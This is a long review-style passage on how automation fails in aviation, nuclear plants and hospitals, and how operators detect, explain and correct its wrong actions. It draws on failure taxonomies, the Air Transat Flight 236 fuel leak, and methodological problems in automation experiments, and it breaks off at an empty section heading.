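An accident can involve several mechanisms. Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 crashed on its approach to Amsterdam in 2009. The automatic throttle had wrongly entered the mode for the last moments before touchdown and reduced power, while the autopilot held the aircraft on its flight path until it stalled. Skraaning and Jamieson count this as both a systemic failure, because the automation worked as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for, and an interaction breakdown, because the mode was unexpected or hidden.

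The journal published fifteen commentaries on the article, and Skraaning and Jamieson revised the taxonomy in reply. They agreed that it should have included failures of design foresight from the start. They also broadened loss of power to cover hydraulic and pneumatic systems, and accepted that failing to switch automation on should be listed alongside switching it off by accident.

Another addition to the taxonomy came from the crash of Aeroflot Nord Flight 821. The original version already covered automation that hides a failing component. In this accident, the automation hid abnormal control conditions by compensating for them until it was disengaged. A pump could do the same by steadily raising the dose of a drug to maintain a bleeding patient's blood pressure. The pressure would look normal until the nurse switched the pump off, and then it would collapse.

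Skraaning and Jamieson acknowledged that these additions had drawbacks. More detailed entries are harder to understand, and entries that mention particular conditions, such as weather, may not apply in other industries.

### Van Paassen and colleagues' alternative

One of the commentaries, *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), offered its own classification by comparing automation with Jens Rasmussen's three levels of human behaviour. At the skill-based level, people carry out practised actions. At the rule-based level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply the response that goes with it. At the knowledge-based level, they reason from an understanding of the system. The automation discussed in the commentary worked at the first two levels, so people had to notice when a rule no longer made sense.

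They sorted failures into four classes. Basic failures are faults in sensors, actuators, power supplies and other hardware. In a design-induced failure, the automation works as programmed but defeats the purpose of its users or even its designers. For example, designers fitted airliners with a device that opens the cockpit door if the cabin loses pressure. When a door plug came off a Boeing 737 MAX in 2024, the cockpit door flew open and blocked a lavatory door.

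Coordination failures occur when people cannot properly observe, understand or control what the automation is doing. One example is "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for a hazard that does not exist and the driver cannot quickly override it. Systemic failures come from complicated interactions among several automated functions, their surroundings and the operators. The Turkish Airlines crash was a systemic failure, as were the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which one sensor fed many functions at once.

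"Systemic" therefore has different meanings in the two classifications. The table applies both of them to the hospital:

| Event | Skraaning and Jamieson | Van Paassen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The pump's motor seizes | Elementary | Basic |
| A faulty sensor makes the pump give unneeded fluid | Systemic | Basic |
| The software gives a patient's history too much weight and misdiagnoses her | Systemic | Design-induced |
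| The pump changes mode without showing it | Interaction breakdown | Coordination |
| One bad reading starts the pump and sets off several conflicting alarms | Systemic, perhaps also interaction breakdown | Systemic |
| A nurse switches the pump off by accident | Human and organisational slip | No matching class |

Skraaning and Jamieson found the four classes intuitive but doubted the theory behind them. They thought basic and design-induced failures correspond well to the skill-based and rule-based levels, but that the other two classes do not clearly match any level.

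The commentary also gives designers a test of whether automation should act alone. Van Paassen and colleagues ask whether people can really control the outcome. If they can't, the automation is acceptable only when little is at stake, or when it is very reliable and works in a setting that designers can define and measure. The computer that controls an aircraft engine passes, because pilots could not make the engine safer by running it by hand. A lift works in a setting that is easy to define, a closed shaft with a fixed number of floors, but a car in traffic meets situations that nobody listed in advance. Automation that treats a patient recovering from surgery can meet such situations too, so by this test a nurse needs a real chance to intervene.

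### Objections to classifying failures by how they arise

Mica Endsley, known for her work on situation awareness, objected that Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy does not separate causes from effects. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a taxonomy only has to classify. They said that showing how one thing leads to another would take a causal diagram, and that they distrust simple chains of cause and effect in complex systems. The reply is fair, but in practice researchers may still classify the same event differently. If a nurse switches off the pump because two buttons look alike, one researcher may record a human slip and another an interaction breakdown, and their totals will not agree.

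Shayne Loft, a psychologist who studies automation, raised a related problem, that the categories may overlap. He asked how an elementary failure that produces inaccurate output differs from an interaction breakdown in which unreliable automation misleads the operator. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the first is a loss of function and the second a weakness in the design of the interaction, although both may affect the operator in similar ways. Loft also asked how hidden faults in the automation's logic, which count as systemic, differ from hidden modes, which count as breakdowns. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, even if unwisely, and create faulty logic by accident. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a nurse facing an unexplained infusion cannot see what the designer intended, and an investigator may need the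 design records to find out.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, doubted that one definition could serve every purpose. People can agree that a failure means falling short of an accepted standard but still disagree about who sets the standard and whether the system includes its staff and managers. Chiou also warned that labels can influence who is blamed. After an accident, "automation failure" draws attention to how engineers developed and tested the technology, while "human performance challenges" draws attention to the operator's training. Neither term draws attention to an organisation or regulator that knew about a problem and did not act on it.

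Chiou's remedy was to allow several labels for one event. An operator who does not understand the automation may have had poor training, a confusing screen or both. If the event had both labels, the people responsible for training and for the screen would have to solve the problem together. Skraaning and Jamieson reworded some entries to guard against misplaced blame, and accepted that other classifications could be equally valid for other purposes. Overlapping labels seem better for recording accidents, but an experimenter still needs to know which mechanism the participants faced.

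Some commentators wanted a wider scope. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* placed failures within a system of many people and machines. Skraaning and Jamieson sympathised, but worried that "automation failure" would cover every bad outcome, and that experimenters could not reproduce such a broad concept even in a realistic simulator.

In the commentary *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), Mumaw argued that human factors specialists should focus on how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is working as designed. Skraaning and Jamieson thought this too narrow and preferred to identify recurring mechanisms before choosing remedies. The two aims are compatible, since a designer who knows that pumps can hide a patient's decline can better judge what the screen needs to show.

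Endsley's most important criticism was that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different categories. Skraaning and Jamieson conceded this and said they were using realistic simulators to study how nuclear plant operators respond to systemic failures. Until there are results, the taxonomy is a list of situations worth testing and can't be used to predict which ones operators will handle badly.

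### Designing a test and responding to an error

A researcher can combine the two kinds of classification to look for that evidence. Suppose the wrong action is always the same: the pump gives no fluid to a bleeding patient. The researcher could present nurses with four versions of the scenario, one for each of Skraaning and Jamieson's groups:

- The pump's motor has seized.
- The pressure sensor has frozen on a normal reading, so the software has no reason to act.
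- The pump has entered a standby mode that its screen does not show.
- A colleague has switched off the automatic mode by accident.

If the simulated patient loses blood at the same rate each time, the severity of the bleeding cannot explain differences in how quickly nurses respond. The warning signs still could, and the experiment might only show that people notice alarms, so the researcher would also need versions in which the motor fails without setting one off.

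A nurse at the bedside needs to know the type of wrong action before the mechanism that caused it. If the pump is giving a harmful drug, the nurse can consider stopping it before anyone knows whether a sensor, the software or a colleague was responsible. If the pump is giving nothing, the patient needs fluid by another route. The type alone does not determine the treatment, because suddenly stopping a drug that is maintaining the patient's blood pressure can be dangerous.

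The mechanism matters when the nurse decides what to trust next. A replacement pump may solve the problem if the motor has seized, but it will receive the same wrong order if the software has misdiagnosed the patient.

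## How does a person detect, explain and correct a wrong automated action?

To recover from an error, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, and the operator then has to work out why and correct it. According to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures in automated systems, Curry and Gai described nearly the same three steps in 1976. They argued that people make mistakes at any of these steps mainly because their mental model (their idea of how the system works) is wrong or their information is incomplete or inaccurate.

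Both problems affected the crew of an airliner that ran out of fuel over the Atlantic in 2001. Automation concealed a fuel leak, and the crew then made the leak worse while trying to correct what looked like a different problem.

### Air Transat Flight 236

The Airbus A330 was flying from Toronto to Lisbon on 24 August 2001 with 306 people on board. In GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), Portugal's accident investigators traced the leak to a fuel pipe on the right engine. Mechanics had fitted mismatched pipes when they replaced the engine a week earlier, and the fuel pipe cracked where a hydraulic pipe pressed against it. The main events were:

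| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:38 | The leak begins |
| 04:58 | The crew makes a routine fuel check, and the quantity is within 1% of the plan |
| 05:04 | The crew notices odd oil readings from the right engine |
| 05:11 to 05:30 | A computer moves 3.2 tonnes of fuel forward from a tank in the tail |
| 05:33 | A message draws attention to uneven fuel in the wings |
| 05:36 | The crew opens the crossfeed valve, which lets fuel from the left wing supply the right engine |
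| 05:45 | The crew diverts to Lajes, in the Azores |
| 05:54 | The crew starts feeding both engines from the right wing |
| 06:13 | The right engine stops |
| 06:26 | The left engine stops |
| 06:45 | The aircraft lands at Lajes without engine power |

Everyone survived, although 18 people were hurt in the evacuation.

### Detection

The A330's fuel computer moves fuel from the tail to the wings without pilot input. On this route it would normally have done so near the end of the flight, to keep 4 tonnes in each inner wing tank. The leak drained the right tank sooner than usual, so the computer refilled it from the tail. The computer worked as designed, but the extra fuel went to the leaking engine.

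The message about uneven fuel appears only when the two sides differ by about 3 tonnes. By 05:33 the right side had lost 6.65 tonnes, but the computer had replaced about 3.5 tonnes by transferring fuel, so the difference had only just passed 3 tonnes. GPIAA estimated that the transfers delayed the message by about 25 minutes.

The pilots could have found the leak sooner by adding the fuel burned to the fuel remaining and comparing the total with the 46.9 tonnes on board at takeoff. By 05:33 the engines had burned about 28 tonnes and 12.2 tonnes remained, which left almost 7 tonnes unaccounted for. Air Transat's procedures required a fuel check at every ten degrees of longitude, according to *Airbus A330-243*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the American aviation regulator. The 04:58 check came only 20 minutes after the leak began, and the next one was not yet due when the message appeared.

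A sign of trouble is useful only if someone looks at it. The N-SEEV model predicts where people look and how soon they notice a change. The N stands for noticing, and the other letters stand for four influences on where the eyes go next:

- Salience is how much something stands out.
- Effort is the work needed to look at it, such as turning the head or calling up another screen.
- Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that there will be something new to see.
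- Value is how much the information matters to the task.

In its simplest form, the model adds these influences together:

attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Each term has a weight, and the higher a place's attraction, the more likely the eyes are to move there next. *N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) uses the model to predict how people divide their attention among displays and how many eye movements they make before they look at a new signal.

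All four influences made the leak hard to notice. The fuel transfer produced only a line of green text, which changed by a single letter when the transfer finished, from "TRIM TANK XFR" to "TRIM TANK XFRD". The same message appears routinely, so the pilots had little reason to think it signalled a problem. They had also put the engine page on the lower screen to study the oil readings, which seemed more important than the fuel at that point. This stopped the fuel page from appearing automatically, so checking the fuel took extra effort. The investigators concluded that the crew was highly unlikely to have noticed the problem before 05:33.

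A more conspicuous message might have helped, but Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that making an alert conspicuous does not guarantee that people notice it. The demands of the task and the rest of the display also matter. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) note that many accidents have happened partly because pilots failed to notice an inconspicuous event away from the centre of their vision. They set out to test the N-SEEV model against 25 studies of how often pilots miss unexpected events.

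A wrong automated action can be easier to notice than a loss of function, because it makes something move. In a 1968 simulator study reviewed by Gawron, Vreuls and colleagues gave pilots autopilot faults during landing approaches. Pilots missed 39 of 216 faults in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered off course. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice the first kind and 7.2 seconds to notice the second.

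How quickly a malfunction develops also affects how soon a person responds. Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots in 1997 with several malfunctions. All of them responded within 5 seconds when the aircraft began to roll rapidly, but they took between 13 and 263 seconds when an instrument showing the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly.

### Explanation

Once automation has responded to a fault, the readings reflect both the fault and the response:

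observed change = effect of the fault + effect of the automation

On the A330, the leak had removed 6.65 tonnes of fuel from the right side and the computer had added 3.5 tonnes, so the pilots saw a difference of about 3 tonnes. Anyone who did not allow for the transfer would have underestimated the fuel loss by about half.

The other symptoms were also misleading. The oil readings were odd because the leak had increased the flow of fuel through a device that uses fuel to cool the engine oil. The pilots found nothing like these readings in their manuals and suspected they were false. When they discovered that they had 8.5 tonnes less fuel than expected, the loss seemed too sudden to be real because they had not noticed it happening over the course of an hour.

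Their correction of the fuel imbalance then removed a symptom of the leak. With the crossfeed valve open, the left wing supplied both engines and the leak, and by about 05:49 the two wings held equal amounts of fuel, although the aircraft was still losing about 13 tonnes an hour.

The pilots came to believe that a computer was giving false readings, and they still thought this possible after the right engine stopped. The investigators attributed this partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits an existing belief and question evidence that does not. Cabin crew looked out of the windows and saw no leaking fuel. This seemed to count against a leak, although it was dark outside.

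Training and design contributed too. Neither pilot had encountered a fuel leak, even in training. The checklist for uneven fuel included a caution to use a different checklist if the crew suspected a leak, but the captain carried out the steps from memory.

Pilots often correct a problem without fully explaining it. *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) examined how pilots in a simulator dealt with breakdowns in coordination with automation. The pilots tended to notice problems late and rarely diagnosed them, because they lacked knowledge or time. They relied instead on general-purpose recovery strategies, which were often inefficient.

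### Stabilising the system first

The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett argues that operators may need to stabilise a system before they know what caused the problem. The nurse with the bleeding patient, for example, may have to keep the patient's blood pressure from collapsing before anyone knows why the software chose the wrong drug.

The crew of a Virgin A340 did something similar in June 1997. They compared the fuel remaining with the fuel used and concluded that there was a leak, but could not tell whether it came from a tank or an engine. They turned back to London, descended to 20,000 feet and switched off the fuel pumps, as their checklist required. The aircraft lost 20 tonnes of fuel and landed safely. An examination after the landing found the leak at a fuel filter on one of the left engines.

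The Air Transat pilots considered a similar checklist. The captain rejected it because he believed it would require a descent to 20,000 feet, which would reduce the aircraft's performance when fuel was already critical. The investigators suggested that framing bias affected this choice. People facing a certain loss often prefer to risk a larger but less likely loss.

The checklist also required closing the crossfeed valve, which was the most important step. This was a good first action whether or not the leak was real. It would protect the fuel in the left wing from a real leak, and if the readings were false, each engine would draw fuel from its own side, as on a normal flight. Operators do not always have such an option, because the safest action for one cause may be dangerous for another.

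### Correction

An operator can correct a wrong automated action in five ways, each of which requires different conditions:

| Correction | What the operator does | When it is possible | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Stops the action before it starts | The automation announces its choice and waits | The nurse refuses the heart drug before the pump starts |
| Override | Gives a different command while the automation stays on | The operator's command takes priority | The nurse lowers the infusion rate that the software chose |
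| Reverse | Undoes the effect | The effect is reversible and there is still time | The nurse gives an antidote |
| Compensate | Counteracts the effect by other means | Another way of influencing the outcome exists | The nurse supports the patient's breathing until a sedative wears off |
| Take over | Turns off the automation and does the task by hand | The operator has working controls and enough skill | The nurse turns off automatic mode and sets each dose |

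Whether an operator can veto an action depends on how the designers set up the automation. GPIAA distinguishes management by consent, in which the automation must get permission before it acts, from management by exception, in which it acts on its own and the operator steps in if necessary. The A330's fuel computer is managed by exception, so the pilots had no chance to veto the transfer. Management by consent gives the operator more control but requires more communication between operator and machine.

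One emergency may require several types of correction. Nobody could reverse the loss of fuel, but at 05:54 the captain compensated by feeding both engines from the right wing. This used fuel that would otherwise have leaked away, and it saved the fuel that remained in the left wing. After both engines stopped, the pilots glided the aircraft to Lajes.

It can be difficult to choose between overriding the automation and disconnecting it to take over. When Beringer gave 29 pilots autopilot and trim malfunctions in 1996, some disconnected the autopilot immediately and others overrode it by hand. An override is useful when only one command is wrong, but the automation may continue to counteract the operator's inputs. Disconnecting it prevents this, but also removes any functions that were still working. Pilots in the 1968 study sometimes misidentified the direction in which control had failed,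 turned off the wrong part of the autopilot, or turned off all of it when only one part was faulty.

### The time condition

Recovery succeeds only if the operator finishes in time:

time to notice + time to explain + time to correct < time until the harm is irreversible

The operator detects, explains and corrects a wrong action one step after another, so the times add up. The total and the time limit are both measured from the moment the wrong action begins. Suppose a pump starts giving a drug ten times too fast, and after 40 seconds the patient will have received a dose that no treatment can reverse. The nurse takes 25 seconds to notice, 20 to work out what is wrong and 5 to stop the pump, which adds up to 50 seconds and is 10 seconds too late. If an alert cuts the time to notice to 10 seconds, the total falls to 35 and the nurse stops the pump 5 seconds before the limit.

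Stopping the pump before working out what went wrong would also work. Even without the alert, noticing the problem and stopping the pump would take 25 + 5 = 30 seconds. Stopping first is safe only if the patient can manage without the drug while the nurse investigates.

These figures are averages, and the time to notice varies from one occasion to the next. In a simplified version of the process N-SEEV describes, the nurse makes one glance a second, and each glance has a 1 in 25 chance of landing on the pump. The nurse then takes 25 seconds on average to notice. An alert that raises the chance to 1 in 10 cuts the average to 10 seconds.

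If explaining and correcting still take 25 seconds, the nurse must notice by the 14th glance to finish in under 40. The probability of doing so is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁴

where *p* is the chance that each glance lands on the pump. This gives 44% without the alert and 77% with it. The alert makes success much more likely, but the nurse would still be too late almost a quarter of the time.

On Flight 236, the leak began at 04:38. The investigators concluded that if the crew had begun the leak checklist before 05:54, closing the crossfeed valve would have saved enough fuel to land with the left engine running. The crew therefore had 76 minutes. They took 55 to notice the problem, which left 21 to explain and correct it. Closing a valve takes very little time, so explaining the problem was the main obstacle.

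A mistaken correction can also shorten the time available. When the crew opened the valve, the flow of fuel out of the left wing increased about sevenfold, from 2.6 tonnes an hour, the normal consumption of one engine, to about 18.9 tonnes an hour.

### Why operators are "out of the loop"

Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they no longer take an active part in controlling a system and so find it harder to step in. Complacency, loss of active engagement and loss of skill can all contribute.

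Complacency mainly delays people in noticing a wrong automated action. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and other work competes with the automation for their attention. The Air Transat crew noticed the fuel leak late, but they had made the only fuel check that procedures required during that period, so their delay alone is not evidence of complacency.

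People can take longer to notice and explain an error when they are not actively controlling the system. A person who steers by hand can feel and see how the system responds to each movement, while someone who only watches has to infer this from the display. In experiments by Kessel and Wickens in 1978, people used a joystick to follow a moving target. When they were in control, they detected changes in the system's responses more quickly and accurately than when they watched automation do the task. The researchers thought the feel of the joystick explained the difference, but changing its resistance did not have the effect they expected.

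Ephrath and Curry had found the opposite in 1977, when 15 professional pilots made simulated landings with no outside visibility. The pilots missed failures only in the part of the flying they controlled by hand. William Rouse's explanation, proposed in 1981, was that manual control helps if it provides useful clues and leaves enough attention to use them. Following a target with a joystick may meet both conditions, but landing an aircraft without seeing outside demands much more attention. Gawron considers this explanation plausible. Manual control is therefore not always an advantage. For example, a nurse who adjusts every pump by hand may have no time to notice that one patient is bleeding.

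Loss of skill mainly affects correction, although operators also need practice at diagnosis. In Kerstholt and Passenier's 2000 study, 30 maritime students diagnosed faults in a simulated ship. One type of support required them to enter values from the affected systems, and the other made the diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but the students took more wrong actions with the automatic version. After the researchers removed the support, those who had entered values solved problems in a more structured way. This shows that automation can prevent people from developing a skill as well as cause them to lose one.

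The landing at Lajes shows how useful a rarely needed skill can be. The captain had no formal training in gliding approaches, but he had landed several other aircraft types with the power off. GPIAA credited his skill with averting a catastrophe.

### The framework of McBride, Rogers and Fisk

McBride and colleagues organized their four groups of variables (automation, person, task and emergent) into a framework for error management. They meant it to build on earlier models and to identify what designers and trainers could change.

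Such a framework contains many possible links, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. An earlier model of automation use by Victor Riley made this visible. In the version that MITRE reproduces, solid arrows mark relationships with experimental support and dotted arrows mark hypotheses. The table does something similar for several links that fit the four groups:

| Group | Proposed link | Evidence |
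|---|---|---|
| Automation | Larger errors are easier to notice | Supported in a small test: two pilots detected larger instrument errors sooner (Gai and Curry, 1977) |
| Automation | People catch fewer failures when automation is more reliable | Supported by experiments on monitoring |
| Person | Practice prevents complacency | Not supported for simple practice, and experts are affected too |
| Person | Training in a particular fault helps people explain it | Suggested by the Air Transat investigation, which was not a controlled test |
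| Task | A second task delays detection | Supported, but the effect depends on the task |
| Emergent | High workload and fatigue make recovery less likely | Supported for return-to-manual accuracy, but not speed |

In 1980, Wickens and Kessel found that mental arithmetic impaired detection when people were watching automation, while a second tracking task impaired it when they were controlling the system by hand. How well someone will detect an error therefore depends on whether the tasks compete for the same mental resources, as well as on how many tasks there are.

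*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined how people dealt with conflicts that automation had missed. Participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a missed conflict for each one-unit rise in workload above their own usual level, and 1.40 times less likely for each such rise in fatigue. Participants whose workload was generally higher than others' did not perform worse, so changes within each person were more informative than differences between people.

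Participants were 1.36 times more likely to resolve a missed conflict for each one-unit rise in their trust in the automation above its usual level. This does not fit the idea that more trust always leads to less checking and worse recovery. But the result is a correlation, and people may have trusted the automation more when they were already coping well.

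## Why is automation that decides and acts harder to study?

Automation that decides and acts is harder to study than alarms because it usually performs several functions at once, its serious errors are rare, and each one changes the situation in which the next occurs. To find out what helps people recover from an error, an experimenter would ideally change one feature of the automation at a time, repeat the error many times and start everyone from the same position each time. Experiments with alarms can come close to this. In Sanchez's farm vehicle, each driver encountered 11 errors in an hour, and a driver who ignored a false alarm could carry on as though nothing had happened.

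### Separating the effects of each stage

Automation that acts has usually already gathered the information, analysed it and made a choice. In the four-number notation for the hospital systems, an experiment that compares (2, 0, 0, 0) with (2, 2, 2, 2) changes three stages at once. If nurses recover more slowly with the full system, the reason could be that they no longer make the diagnosis, no longer choose the treatment or no longer set the pump.

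Comparing systems that differ by a single stage, such as (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 0), helps isolate that stage's effect. But adding a stage can change how people use the earlier ones. A nurse who has to choose the treatment must read the diagnosis first, while one who receives a recommendation can skip the diagnosis. Recovery might then suffer because the nurse ignored the diagnosis, even though both systems have the same diagnostic software.

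The designer's description of a system may also be a poor guide to what its users still do. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI decision aids often unintentionally automate people's decisions instead of supporting them. If the aid replaces a person's own analysis, that person risks becoming a passive supervisor. Two products sold as "decision support" could therefore require very different amounts of thinking from their users.

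It is also hard to keep the error the same across systems. If the software misdiagnoses bleeding as heart failure, a nurse whose system only diagnoses has to reject a diagnosis, whereas a nurse with the full system has to deal with a drug that is already running. The experimenter could instead give both nurses a patient who is already receiving the wrong drug, but with the diagnostic system a person must have started the infusion, so the error would no longer be the automation's alone.

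The most thorough solution is to test every combination of manual and automated stages. With four stages, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 3⁴ = 81 if each stage can also be partly automated. Some would be odd to use, such as software that chooses a treatment only after the nurse has measured everything and typed in a diagnosis.

### Ranks instead of measurements

Researchers can learn more by pooling experiments, but they then need a common scale for very different systems. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves performance while the automation works but makes performance fall further when the automation goes wrong, as taller trees fall harder.

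The meta-analysis ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and by people's performance with them. Ranks do not show the size of an effect. Suppose nurses recover from 90%, 88% and 86% of errors with three increasingly automated systems in one experiment, and from 90%, 60% and 20% in another. If all the differences are statistically significant, both experiments produce the same ranks, although a hospital might accept the losses in the first but not the second. The analysis also treated any difference that was not significant as a tie, so a real loss in a small experiment could count as no effect. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this method can support conclusions about performance.

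None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis compared a higher level of automation at an earlier stage with a lower level at a later stage. Such a pair cannot be ranked, and the meta-analysis did not require ranking one. As a result, a hospital cannot use its results to judge whether software that makes the whole diagnosis would be safer than software that only suggests treatments.

Real systems can be even harder to place on a scale of automation levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report on flight automation, which found that several airlines had written policies around a simple hierarchy of levels and later dropped it. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, so the combinations do not fall into a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful, and nobody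 said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who chose these examples, are critics of using levels. They acknowledge that the car industry has adopted a scale of levels, though that scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance.

### When participants' situations diverge

An experimenter can usually present the next event as planned after a false alarm, but after a wrong action the situation depends on how each participant responded. Suppose a simulated pump gives a drug that lowers a patient's blood pressure by 5 mmHg a minute. The pressure starts at 100 and becomes dangerous at 70. A quick nurse stops the pump after one minute, when the pressure is 95, and a slow nurse stops it after four minutes, when it is 80. If the pump makes the same error again before the pressure recovers, the quick nurse has five minutes to stop it and the slow nurse has two.

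If the slow nurse fails the second time, the experimenter cannot tell whether this nurse is worse at recovery or had a harder problem. Adjusting for the patient's blood pressure does not fully solve this. The pressure partly reflects how well the nurse handled the first error, so the adjustment would remove some of the difference the experimenter wants to measure.

Resetting the simulator after every error makes the responses comparable again, but it also removes the accumulated consequences that make real errors dangerous. Realistic simulators usually keep those consequences. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. During a routine test, a relief valve stuck open. The fault mattered again during a plant disturbance and after an automatic reactor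 shutdown. The best response was to close another valve in the same line, which some crews did early, some late and some never. By the later phases, the crews also had different amounts of other work waiting.

### The first failure happens only once

People who supervise reliable automation may meet very few serious errors in years of work, so their response to the first one is especially important. Loft notes that people often detect a first failure poorly and later ones better. An experiment with many failures therefore mostly measures how people respond once they already know that the automation can fail.

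Studying first failures alone leaves the experimenter with much less data. If 30 people each deal with 20 alarm errors, there are 600 observations. If each of them deals with one first failure, there are 30. Suppose half of the 30 catch the failure. The 95% margin of error is then

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percentage points. The true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

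By the same formula, 600 observations would have a margin of 4 points, but only if they were independent. They are not, because a careful person tends to catch most errors and a careless person tends to miss them. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of errors each person deals with and ρ is how closely one person's responses resemble each other, from 0 (no more than two strangers' responses would) to 1 (all the same). If ρ is 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, and the 600 observations are worth 125 independent ones.

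| Experiment with 30 people | Observations | Equivalent independent observations | Margin of error around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 alarm errors each, if ρ were 0 | 600 | 600 | 4 points |
| 20 alarm errors each, if ρ is 0.2 | 600 | 125 | 9 points |
| One first failure each | 30 | 30 | 18 points |

Comparing two systems takes many more people, because each person can experience a first failure only once and each system therefore needs its own group. If 50% of people would catch the failure with one system and 70% with the other, the experiment needs about 90 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each session also has to last long enough for people to get used to the automation working. In three experiments on a test track, 106 people each supervised a self-driving car for about half an hour before the car in front swerved to reveal an obstacle.

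To use fewer crews, the nuclear experiment had each crew work with all four versions of the automation, and a valve failed every time. Endsley objected that after the first fault the crews were unlikely to be surprised by another. The experimenters had randomised the order of the versions, which prevents practice from systematically favouring one version but does not make the later faults more surprising.

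Measuring response times gives more information about each person than recording only whether they caught the failure. But some people never respond, and leaving them out would make the group look faster than it was, so researchers have to include them in the analysis as not having responded by the end of the session.

Alarms have first failures too, but false alarms are so common in some workplaces that designers also need to know how people respond to the hundredth one. Experimenters can study that with repeated errors. Repeated errors are less realistic for automation that acts, because people would stop using it sooner, as a hospital would with a pump that kept giving the wrong drug.

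### Failures that participants cannot predict

Loft has also criticised how most experiments, including his own, present failures. Participants usually get a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they can learn only how often the automation fails. In the aviation and defence settings he has observed, reliability depends on the circumstances, and operators learn when they are likely to need to step in. A nurse might learn, for example, that the diagnostic software does badly with patients who have a history of heart disease, and check those patients more carefully. An experiment that presents wrong diagnoses at random makes this knowledge useless, so it may underestimate how well experienced nurses would cope.

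An experimenter can tie the automation's errors to something participants can discover. In some studies of people directing uncrewed vehicles, the automation gives bad advice because the commander's aims have changed, or because it has not taken fog or a road block into account. But people may need to see several errors before they recognise a pattern, and Loft also wants more research on single, rare failures. He admits that the two requests are in tension. One compromise would be to teach people the automation's weaknesses during training and then give them a single error in the test. This would measure how they use what they know, though the error would surprise them less.

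Experiments also use a narrow range of failures, at least in driving research. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of driving automation and sorted 93 failure events using Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy. Of these, 82 (88%) were interaction breakdowns in which the car entered an unexpected or hidden mode. They also counted 22 events in which the driver had to take over, possibly because of an elementary failure such as broken hardware. The groups evidently overlap, since the counts total more than 93. Only two studies used a systemic failure, in which equipment and software work badly together.

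These figures partly contradict Skraaning and Jamieson, who had suggested that researchers relied almost entirely on the sudden, unexplained loss of a function, but they support the wider complaint that experiments lack variety. Kanaan and Donmez suggested several reasons for this. Researchers may have to guess how new technology will fail, or may lack the resources to create realistic failures. Some research questions do not require different kinds of failure, and familiar scenarios are convenient.

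### What counts as an automation failure?

Even with enough participants and realistic events, researchers may disagree about whether an experiment tested the right thing. In the nuclear simulator, the automation was a computer system that helped crews carry out procedures. When the relief valve stuck open, the conditions for the next step were not met, so the system could not continue. Jamieson and Skraaning treated this as an automation failure and found that crews handled it no worse with more automation.

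Wickens and colleagues replied that only the valve had failed, while the support system kept working. In their view, a proper test would make the support system suddenly unavailable, or have it suggest a wrong step or fail to report something critical. The distinction is reasonable because more support could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve when the support system is working properly, so the lack of any decline would not be surprising.

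For the crew, though, the system stopped helping when something went wrong. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that operators regard any loss of automation support as an automation failure, whatever the cause. Endsley agreed with most of the other criticisms of the nuclear experiment, but she considered the stuck valve representative of many automation failures.

Other researchers have used much broader definitions. In 2017 Sebok and Wickens took a view of automation failure that covers any unexpected behaviour by the automation. Applied to the hospital, the narrow and broad definitions give different answers:

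| Event | Narrow: the automation itself fails or makes an error | Broad: the automation does something unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| The software recommends the wrong drug | Failure | Failure |
| A blocked line makes a working pump stop without warning | Not a failure | Failure |
| The pump changes mode as designed, but the nurse does not expect it | Not a failure | Failure |

How researchers define an automation error affects how easily evidence can count against a theory. Under a narrow definition, they can set aside contrary results whenever the fault began outside the automation, while under a broad one they can count almost any mishap as support, including one in which a new nurse misunderstood a pump that was working well.

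Researchers could avoid part of this dispute by stating before an experiment which events count and how they expect each to affect performance. They could also include both a stuck valve and a wrong instruction in one experiment. If more automation made crews worse at catching the wrong instruction but not at handling the valve, the narrow definition would prove useful.

Wickens and colleagues raised another objection that does not depend on the definition. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between better performance in normal operation and worse performance after a failure. The nuclear experiment did not measure performance in normal operation, so it could test only one side of the trade-off.

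### Students and professionals

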